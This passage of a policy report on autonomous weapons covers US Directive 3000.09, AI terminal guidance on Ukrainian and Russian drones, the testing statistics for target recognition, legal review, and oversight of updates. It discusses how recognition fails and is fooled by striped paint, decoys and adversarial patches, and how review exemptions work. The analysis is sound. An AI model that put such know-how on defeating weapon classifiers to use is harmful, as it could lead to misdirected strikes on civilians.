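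The 2023 version of the directive also made some supervised weapons more dependent on their communication links. Scharre notes that it no longer requires a supervised weapon defending a base to be in the same place as people, who could shut it down by hand. Operators of a supervised weapon must still be able to intervene after a failure, and failures include jamming. On a strict reading, a remote weapon therefore qualifies as supervised only if it stops firing when its link fails, but the directive doesn't state this explicitly.

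President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update to the directive, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The Pentagon had 90 days to complete it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. That deadline fell in early September 2026, but officials were still revising the directive late that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays the Washington Post. The 2023 text was therefore still in force.

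US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Remote monitoring needs a working link, which makes the missing clause on lost communication more important.

### Guidance for the last stretch in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both attack with small drones whose pilots steer by live video. When jamming breaks up the video, the pilot can no longer aim. A speaker at an event recorded in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* described one remedy, an add-on module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, that helps the pilot recognise an object and lock on to it. The module's software then steers the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

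The pilot still finds the target, decides to attack it and locks on. The Kyiv Independent compares the technique to the focus tracking on an ordinary digital camera. Once locked on, the drone no longer needs the link to attack the object the pilot picked. In the directive's terms, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, gives a success rate of 10–20% without the guidance and around 70–80% with it. At those rates, a force would need on average five to ten drones per hit without the guidance and fewer than one and a half with it. The founder of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes these modules, told the Kyiv Independent that the rate rose from 20% to 80%. That figure comes from one brigade's preliminary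 results with the company's products, and the company has an interest in it.

Both figures measure how often drones hit what they were aimed at. They don't show how often the pilot had chosen a lawful target, or who was near it.

In early 2025 about 0.5% of drones had such guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025), which also reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted it in at least half of the drones it bought that year. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes how both sides had difficulties with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, and expanded their use of drones on fibre-optic cables instead.

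### Losing the target and finding it again

In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Nobody had chosen the debris as a target. The footage doesn't show why the drone turned, and the only loss seems to have been the drone. If a bus had been there instead of debris, the pilot's choice of a lawful target would not have protected its passengers.

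Homing and choosing a new target are easy to tell apart while the chosen object stays in view. If a vehicle drives behind a building, the software has to work out which of the objects that it sees next is the same one. The longer the gap, the larger the area where the vehicle might be:

expected lookalikes = lookalikes per square kilometre × π × (vehicle speed × time out of sight)²

Suppose the vehicle moves at 10 metres per second, and a town has 100 lookalikes per square kilometre while open country has 0.5.

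| Time out of sight | Distance it may have moved | Lookalikes within that distance, town | Lookalikes within that distance, open country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 30 m | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| 10 seconds | 100 m | 3 | 0.02 |
| 30 seconds | 300 m | 28 | 0.14 |

Tripling the gap makes the number nine times as large. The object that reappears after three seconds in open country is almost certainly the one the pilot chose. But after half a minute in a town, a drone that attacks the best match is in effect searching for any vehicle of that type, which the pilot never authorised. The tracker can narrow the search using the vehicle's last direction and appearance, but appearance helps least with lookalikes.

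Under the US directive, the seeker of a missile that locks on after launch should be likely to find only chosen targets. The same standard would suit reacquiring a lost target. A drone could resume its attack as long as the chosen target was probably the only candidate in view, and would have to abort after that. The time allowed for reacquisition would be a few seconds in a town and perhaps much longer in a desert.

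When the chosen target has gone for good, any such drone whose software also holds a list of object types to attack may start searching for another target. Without other targets in its software, the drone can only home in on the chosen one.

### Weapons reported to choose their own targets

In March 2025 Bondar said that "killer robots" were not deployed in Ukraine (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). But Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes ten drones that attacked a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two soldiers. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the selected area. Both accounts can be true, because the attack was a test rather than a deployment. But if the drones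 are meant to kill everything in the selected area, the target profile protects nobody there, and only the area's boundary limits whom they kill.

Russia's V2U, a loitering munition used in combat since February 2025, chose its own targets during months of trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The article also reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in 2026 against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

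The best-documented case is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Russian operators sent a Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, towards a petrol station. Its software had been trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks and was to pick the exact point of impact near the end of the flight. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. Bondar called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

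The evidence is fairly specific, though it comes mainly from Ukrainian officers and investigators, who belong to one side of the war. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drones had no antennas for remote control, and that unencrypted data on the computer module included the types of object the software was trained to attack. Nvidia, which makes the module, confirmed what the hardware was. The list of object types is stronger evidence of autonomous targeting than the hardware is, because a drone can use the same computer just to navigate.

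Headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) omit the important detail that people chose the petrol station. If the station was the target, the software only refined the aim, but if the target was a particular tank, the software selected it. The US directive lets an operator select a discrete group, and the tanks at one petrol station might count as one. It would be clearer whether the drone was an autonomous weapon if investigators established what it would have done on finding no tanks there. A drone that then searched for tanks elsewhere in the city would plainly be one.

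The deaths had more to do with navigation than with target selection, because the drone never reached its target. A pilot with a working video link might have steered around the building. But people had chosen the target, and a pilot would still have been attacking a petrol station, which the law presumes to be civilian if there is doubt about its use.

El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) notes that some experts argue such weapons are safer, while the ICRC strongly opposes using them without human involvement. The argument for safety is most plausible when the alternative is a drone that flies blindly to a set of coordinates. Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* reports that AI-guided drones can be more precise than those. Planners could go further and use recognition only as an extra condition, so that the drone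 strikes the chosen coordinates if the expected object is there and aborts if it isn't. This would restrict the weapon more than coordinates alone, whereas letting the software pick any target it recognises would restrict it less.

### The argument from jamming

A weapon that needs human approval can still be useful under jamming if the approval comes before the link is lost. The argument that jamming makes such a weapon useless assumes that approval has to come at the last moment. The best evidence against this is from Ukraine, where the reported jump in hit rates to 70–80% came from drones whose pilots had chosen the target before the link failed. Most of the benefit usually credited to autonomy therefore didn't require a machine to choose the target.

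An earlier approval is often only slightly less current. At 20 metres per second, a drone covers the last 1,000 metres in 50 seconds. With an average of one civilian vehicle an hour, as in the earlier example, the chance that one arrives in that time is about 1.4%. If jamming cuts the link 5 kilometres out, the chance rises to almost 7%, and the pilot may not have been able to see the target.

Fibre-optic cable lets the pilot see and steer all the way to the target, and radio jamming doesn't affect it. Both armies adopted it on a large scale, which is evidence against the claim that jamming leaves autonomy as the only option. But the drone has to carry the cable, which limits its range, and the cable can snag or break. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that countermeasures are in development and predicts that AI targeting will be the next phase.

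Aborting reduces the number of successful attacks by an amount that can be estimated. Suppose a force launches 100 drones, jamming cuts off 40 before their pilots choose a target, and 75% of the rest hit. If the 40 abort, the force gets 45 hits instead of 75, and it would need to launch 67 more drones under the same jamming to make up the difference. Suppose instead that the 40 search for targets, each over 5 square kilometres with 0.5 lookalikes per square kilometre. If the software mistakes 1% of lookalikes for targets, the expected number of wrong strikes is about one. If the true rate is 20%, the expected number is about 16, assuming that no drone finds a real target first.

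For cheap drones, then, much of the burden of keeping human approval is having to buy more of them. The burden is greater if the missing hits would have stopped an assault on the force's own soldiers. More drones also need more pilots, which may be the stronger reason for autonomy. The Fourth Law's founder hopes that full autonomy could multiply Ukraine's drone forces "by a factor of 100", according to the Kyiv Independent. This argument is about labour and would apply equally without jamming. Pressure for autonomy is also growing. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that President Zelenskyy has warned that AI may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027.

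The argument from jamming is strongest for targets far behind the front, where a radio link may never work and a cable can't reach. There the realistic choice is between narrow advance permission and no attack. The software has little to decide if it may only strike a radar at a known site, within a few hours and a few hundred metres, but nearly everything to decide if it may hunt for trucks along a supply road. Fuel storage, which Ukraine reportedly attacked in its Crimean tests, is a harder case even when it stays in one place, because a fuel tank that supplies an army can look much like one that supplies a petrol station. Planners therefore have to establish which it is before launch.

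## Testing the limits and controlling later changes

A commander who sends a weapon against one radar at a known site relies on it to recognise the radar, stay inside the boundary and stop on time. Engineers can verify the firing rule mathematically, but only tests can show how well the weapon recognises targets. According to Scharre, the 2012 US directive called for testing to "ensure" that weapons work as intended, while the 2023 version has the softer requirement of "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more realistic, since no number of trials can guarantee the result of the next, but the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

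### What simulations and trials can show

A computer can simulate a million missions, including failures too rare or dangerous to stage. Simulation works well for testing interlocks, because testers can stop the clock or feed in a false position and see whether the weapon still fires. It works less well for testing recognition. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) simulated snow by scattering small grey dots over photographs. This is a fair way to compare classifiers, but real snow also covers the vehicle and changes the ground around it.

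Range trials can mislead even though they use the real sensors and the real weapon. The M85 submunition failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as in the Norwegian firing tests. In trials of target recognition, if testers put out only tanks, software that labels every vehicle a tank gets a perfect score. They also have to put out buses, tractors and ordinary trucks, and count how often the weapon would have fired at them.

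The U.S. Department of Defense directive also requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing this takes people who play the enemy, watch what the weapon does and change their methods in response. Because they look for the worst case, their success rate doesn't predict how often the weapon will fail in ordinary use. If they find no weakness, the weapon may be robust, or the team may not have thought of the right attack.

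### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose testers show a weapon 300 lookalikes, one per trial, and it ignores them all. If p is the chance that it would fire at a lookalike, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers working at 95% confidence rule out any p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which for small p gives:

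p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could therefore still be about 1%. It may be much lower, but the trials can't show that.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Trials needed if one fails | Time for the clean trials, at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 20 months |

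In the earlier model mission, a weapon passed about 50 lookalikes in an hour. With a 1% error rate, it would make one wrong engagement every two missions on average, so 300 clean trials aren't nearly enough. To show that it makes no more than one wrong engagement per 100 missions, testers would need to show an error rate below 0.02% per lookalike, which takes about 15,000 clean trials.

A weapon that meets the limit can also fail such a test. If the limit is one error in 10,000 trials and the weapon averages one in 30,000, it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error.

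The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If testers make ten passes a day for 30 days, and each day's light and weather determine whether all ten succeed or fail, they have only 30 independent trials. The failure rate could then be almost 10%.

It also assumes that the trials resemble the missions. Suppose all 300 trials took place in dry weather, and 5% of missions will be in snow. The trials contain no information about snow, where the weapon might fail every time. The overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. More dry-weather trials cannot bring that upper limit below 5%.

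### New surroundings and deception

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several ways in which conditions can depart from those in training. In a label shift, the mix of objects changes but each kind looks the same. For example, a weapon that moves from a desert to a town may meet 200 times as many lookalikes, and planners can multiply the expected number of false alarms accordingly. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for example in brightness or contrast. The error rate may then change too, so planners can't correct for the shift by calculation.

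Recognition accuracy can fall sharply when a system is used in surroundings unlike those it was trained on. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) tested ten recognition methods on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, taken from a drone. When the researchers split the images at random into training and test sets, the best method identified 96.4% correctly. When they trained the methods on images taken on open ground and tested them on images from a city, a factory area and woodland, accuracy was between 12.9% and 33.6%.

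Shaya (2026) investigated why in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* On an older set of radar images of ten military vehicles, a modern network still chose the right vehicle 73.3% of the time after Shaya blanked out the vehicle, compared with 10% for guessing. The network had learned the ground each vehicle stood on. On the newer images, its accuracy fell from 96.8% in the scenes it had trained on to 22.8% in new ones. Hiding the background raised accuracy in new scenes only to 30.8%, so the background explained only part of the drop.

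Accuracy also fell when Shaya tested the network at viewing angles it had not been trained on. It was 83–89% when training and testing used the same single angle, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

These aren't rates of wrongful strikes. The network had to choose among 40 types, and mistaking one make of car for another wouldn't cause a strike if neither was a target. Some changes also matter much less. The best method in *ATRNet-STAR* still scored about 89% after a change of radar frequency band. But classifiers are commonly tested on a random split of one collection of images, and here that test gave almost no warning of the drop in accuracy elsewhere.

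Ordinary cameras have similar problems. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested one classifier on military vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. It scored 81%, 88% and 45%, depending on the quality of the video. The sample was only 289 images, but reporting just the average would have hidden the 45% score.

An enemy can also change conditions on purpose. In 2026 Russian forces painted trucks with bold stripes, apparently to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told the outlet that a person can easily recognise the painted trucks, but a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images. The Russians could then change the paint again, he said. A truck with a different, swirling pattern had already appeared.

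Retraining also poses a risk to civilians, because a target profile wide enough to include any brightly painted truck will include more civilian trucks. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy similarly told RFE/RL that nobody would want a system trained on military buses to extend the category to school buses.

Decoys can cause a weapon to strike something that isn't a target. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* describes pickup trucks carrying dummies in uniform and reports that there is no reliable data on whether the decoys work.

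Experiments on printed patterns meant to defeat aerial recognition are also inconclusive. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that such patterns lowered an older detector's confidence outdoors, but that simulation was a poor guide to which would work best. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, detected no effect in a physical trial. However, the trial could only bound the success rate at 13.3% or below, so it could not rule out the 12.1% that simulation had predicted. As with 300 clean trials, a small test that finds no effect can still miss a substantial one.

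Armed forces could watch for such changes after they field a weapon, but the weapon's own confidence is not a reliable guide. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that a common family of methods, which estimate accuracy from the detector's own output, tends to overstate it when conditions shift. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines tools that detect the shift itself, including how long they take. Any delay matters because an alarm raised after a mistaken strike can only help prevent later ones.

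### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the U.S. Department of Defense directive requires weapons that need senior approval to have a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding. It also requires legal reviews of modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

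Whether a rifle shot is lawful depends mostly on the person who fires it. The lawfulness of an autonomous weapon's strike also depends on how reliably the target profile separates tanks from buses in a particular place, so the lawyers need the engineers' test results. The phrase "some or all circumstances" allows reviewers to find a weapon lawful against warships on the open sea but unlawful near a port full of ferries, and the conditions they set then become engagement limits.

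The article has obvious weaknesses. It sets no method for reviews, each state reviews its own weapons, and no state has to publish the result. It also doesn't define when a modified weapon becomes a new one, which matters much more for software than it did for artillery.

### Updates, retraining and learning

The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires further testing of changes made to a weapon after its initial operational tests, to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features. Testers also have to look for new operating states. In the four-state weapon described earlier, an update might let the weapon go from tracking to firing when the link fails. Such a change may require tests of the whole weapon.

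A modified autonomous weapon that has already passed senior review must go through it again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Scharre considers this addition particularly important. But the text doesn't define "substantially", so a developer could make 20 small updates, none of them substantial, and end up with a very different weapon. Comparing each version with the one officials approved rather than with the previous version would close this gap.

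The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Quick changes help when someone discovers a dangerous fault, but they leave less time for thorough testing. If the enemy repaints its trucks every month, for example, testers cannot spend 20 months on trials of each new classifier.

Keeping the interlocks separate lets engineers replace the classifier without losing the evidence for the clock, the counter and the boundary check, but they still lose the evidence for recognition. Van Woerden and colleagues retrained the final layer of a classifier on military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clean images from 55.6% to 88.0%. Its robustness score for snow, which is the average accuracy over all levels of simulated snow divided by the accuracy on clean images, fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying that score by the accuracy on clean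 images gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before retraining and 32% after, a gain of less than two percentage points.

Adding training data can even make some errors more common. In one of Shaya's experiments, the training data included images from a new viewing angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. The network recognised those few types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had any images from that angle, because it classified most of them as types that did. An update that adds pictures of tanks from a new angle, but none of buses, might likewise make the weapon more likely to mistake a bus for a tank.

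If a weapon keeps learning after activation, its classifier keeps changing, and earlier test results no longer apply to it. If 50 weapons learn separately, they end up with 50 different classifiers. A force can get much of the benefit of continued learning by collecting images in the field, retraining the classifier at a base, testing it, and then installing the same version on every weapon.

### Dormant modes and shared targets

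Some weapons can change a great deal without new software if a dormant autonomous mode is switched on. Suppose such a weapon is tested in a semi-autonomous mode with the careful operator of the earlier example, who rejects 90% of false detections. If fewer than 1% of lookalikes lead to a strike in those trials, the software alone could be mistaking as many as 10% of them for targets. Switching on the autonomous mode would remove the operator's refusals and could make wrongful strikes ten times as common. The U.S. Department of Defense directive forbids commanders to use or modify weapons in this way without specific approval, apart from exempt uses such as the supervised defence of ships and bases.

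Sharing target data between weapons can increase or reduce errors. Suppose ten weapons each see the same bus, and each has an independent 1% chance of labelling it a tank. The chance that at least one mislabels it is 9.6%. If the weapons accept each other's labels, one mistake can lead all ten to attack the bus. If two weapons must separately identify the bus as a tank before any may fire, the chance of a strike falls to 0.4%. This benefit largely disappears if the second weapon receives the first one's label before making its own, or if all ten run the same software and make the same mistakes. Testing weapons one at a time can't reveal either problem.

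The directive leaves room for judgement about which changes matter. A reasonable criterion is whether the earlier test results still apply to the weapon that will be used.

| Change | Evidence that no longer counts | What to repeat before use |
|---|---|---|
| Fix to software isolated from targeting and firing | None | A check that the isolation still holds |
| Retrained classifier, same target types | All recognition results | Recognition trials in every approved condition |
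| New target type, terrain or season | Recognition results for the new case, and the legal findings based on them | Recognition trials and legal review |
| Changed interlock or new route to firing | Proofs and tests of the firing rule | Whole-weapon tests and legal review |
| Autonomous mode switched on | Trials in which an operator could refuse | Whole-weapon trials, legal and senior review |
| New link for sharing targets | Trials of weapons on their own | Group trials and legal review |
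| New enemy paint or decoys | Recognition results for the affected targets | Trials against an adaptive opponent |

The last row involves no change to the weapon at all, so a system that reviews only software updates would miss it.

### What a log has to contain

After a strike, investigators need to compare what the weapon did with what someone had permitted. The U.S. Department of Defense directive calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't list what a log must contain. To show whether a strike was authorised, it would need at least:

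- the permission itself, with its limits, its expiry time, and who gave it to which weapon
- the mode, software version and limits in force, and who last changed them
- the raw sensor data, along with the label and the software's confidence in it
- the time, the estimated positions of weapon and target, the number of earlier engagements, and the result of each interlock check
- the state of the link, what the operator saw and for how long, and which controls they used
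- the trigger signal, and any later finding about what the weapon hit.

The raw data is essential because, if the system mistook a bus for a tank and the log held only the word "tank", the strike would look authorised. A record of controls would also have helped settle what happened in the F/A-18 shootdown.

Logs should also include strikes that operators refused or interlocks blocked, which accident reports leave out. These entries would make a proposed US incident repository more useful.

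A loitering munition normally destroys its log when it hits something. The control station can keep a copy of the permission and settings from before launch, and the weapon can transmit the rest during its approach, but jamming may block that transmission. If a weapon attacks without a link, there may be no record of its last minutes. To make tampering visible, each log entry can include a code calculated from the previous entry, so that the codes no longer match if an entry is deleted.

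### US testing capacity in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered it to cut staff and drop any function that the law didn't require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its table of authorised civilian posts adds up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) gives the starting figure as 126, which may count staff differently. On either count, the office regained less than half of the posts it lost.

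The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, though GAO says several factors contributed. As of February 2026, the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times (2026). DOT&E staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The staff have an interest in reporting such a risk, and they did not identify a known faulty weapon, but the workload figures support their account.

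GAO also wants faster testing. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports 13 recommendations GAO made in December 2025 for updating the Pentagon's policies.

Monitoring after fielding also looks weak. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. The office that teaches staff about the Pentagon's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

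Outsiders can now check less of this themselves. The Straits Times reports that on 30 July 2026 the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual test reports because, it said, adversaries could use AI to assemble them into profiles of American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, but the reports were also one of the public's main sources on whether US weapons work. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that hiding malfunctions could lead to service members' deaths.

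The Pentagon plans to use a different source of evidence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter under which the department will choose which autonomous systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat performance. The letter gives no date for the start of operational testing. Soldiers using the systems could find faults that tests on a range would miss, especially against an enemy who adapts. But combat results tend to count hits, including any on the wrong target that nobody has checked.

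## National rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

Most of the American testing duties described so far come from the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive sets requirements for design, testing and use, but doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. It also requires senior officials to approve some weapons twice before the armed forces can field them.

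### What the directive demands

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define the appropriate level. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A captain who studies the traffic around the ship and then switches the Phalanx to automatic mode could meet the requirement without approving any particular shot.

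Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguous wording when it revised the directive. The criticism is fair, since two officers could read the same phrase and reach opposite conclusions about a loitering munition. A fixed level would be hard to write, though, because a rule strict enough for a drone over a town would leave a ship defenceless against a fast missile.

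The second requirement is that a weapon must keep its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, points out that the 2012 version limited only time, and concludes that the department can no longer field weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

But the directive sets no maximum time or area. In the earlier model, a weapon that searches a strip 1 km wide at 100 km/h for 12 hours covers 1,200 square kilometres. With 0.5 lookalikes per square kilometre and a 1% error rate, it would make six wrong engagements on average. It could still satisfy the directive's wording on time and area if the commander intended a mission of that size. The directive also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", which could include target types and a cap on engagements,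 but it names neither.

Under the glossary's definition of minimising failures, the department's designers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. They don't have to reach the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. This standard is reasonable for any weapon, but the directive lets officials decide what risk is acceptable in each case.

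### The belief that a person must approve every strike

The directive doesn't require a human decision for each engagement, though many people, including some in the US military, think it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* gives the example of Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on requirements for defence against drones and said in February 2021 that existing policy meant "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorise the engagement. CSIS says he was wrong. It was writing about the 2012 text, but the department kept the wording on human judgment in 2023, and the Congressional Research Service confirms that the current text doesn't require manual control either.

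Official statements may perpetuate the mistake. NDTV reported that a Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing practice, which can be stricter than the rule. The statement is also true only if "AI" excludes older automation, because a Phalanx in automatic mode selects and strikes targets by itself.

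This mistake may lead an officer to turn down a lawful and useful defensive system, or a member of Congress to see no need for a law, on the assumption that the Pentagon already forbids the same things.

### Senior review and how a weapon avoids it

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. In the first review, the officials check the design and the test plans, including whether the way the weapon selects targets accounts for risks to things that are not targets. In the second, they check the test results, how well operators understand the weapon, and whether somebody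 is monitoring for changes in its surroundings that could make it fail.

Four kinds of weapon don't need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and that engage only equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

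The Phalanx falls in the second group when it defends its own ship under supervision. A loitering munition that hunts for tanks falls in none of the groups, so it needs both approvals. Any autonomous weapon that selects people as targets also needs both, and the ICRC would ban such weapons outright.

The third exemption was added in 2023, and Scharre notes that it lacks a condition attached to the second. A supervised gun on a crewed ship is exempt only for local defence against urgent or massed attacks, but the same gun on an uncrewed boat is exempt without that restriction, even though nobody aboard is in danger. It would make more sense to restrict the gun on the uncrewed boat instead, since a navy can accept losing a boat while someone checks a contact.

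A project team could also avoid review by never asking whether it needed one. The 2023 text makes this harder. It calls for acquisition guidance that requires programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review. The requirements for human judgment, time and area still apply, but the waiver removes the approvals, so senior officials no longer check that the weapon meets them. Since the defence act for fiscal 2026, the department has had to tell the defence committees of Congress about each waiver within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

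It is unknown how often the review has stopped or changed a weapon. A Congressional Research Service report quoted by Lawfare said that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through it. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Congress now requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. These reports go to the defence committees, so outsiders still can't tell how demanding the review is.

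### New doctrine and an overdue directive

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to NDTV, the document describes current systems in which a human initiates actions, and future ones in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. Humans would then move from approving each target towards vetoing targets. The doctrine also says that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

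These passages are in a chapter about the future and don't authorise anyone to field such a weapon. The document warns against relying too much on AI output and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. It also keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. The newest public edition dates from 2018.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered the directive to be rewritten within 90 days. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also requires a review every year. The new text must ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's wider policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. That policy also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, so the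 memorandum could support either a looser directive or a stricter one.

By early December, three months after the deadline, there was no public report of a new version. The law requires the department to explain the changes to the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a new version. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules, and it is not publicly known what will change.

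Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Pentagon to ask how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops (Gallego, 2026). He questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger accidents with hastily fielded weapons, because a host country could respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. The Patriot shootdowns make the concern about hitting American troops credible. The warning about deliberately triggered accidents is more speculative, but an enemy who has learned what fools a classifier could use that knowledge to cause a strike as well as to avoid one.

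An annual review can help the directive keep up with technology. The department left the 2012 text in place for ten years, while machine learning changed how weapons recognise targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* observes that the directive now has a fixed revision cycle for the first time. However, a weapon that takes five years to develop could be subject to five versions of the rule, and a programme office that dislikes a requirement may be tempted to wait for it to be removed.

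CSIS also argues that the definition of a weapon system should cover the whole chain from sensor to strike. This would close a gap in the directive, which barely applies when software picks a building and staff pass the coordinates to an ordinary cruise missile. The missile selects nothing, although a program may have done most of the selecting. Senior review might not have improved the target lists used against Iran, because the fault at Minab was an old entry in a database.

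### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

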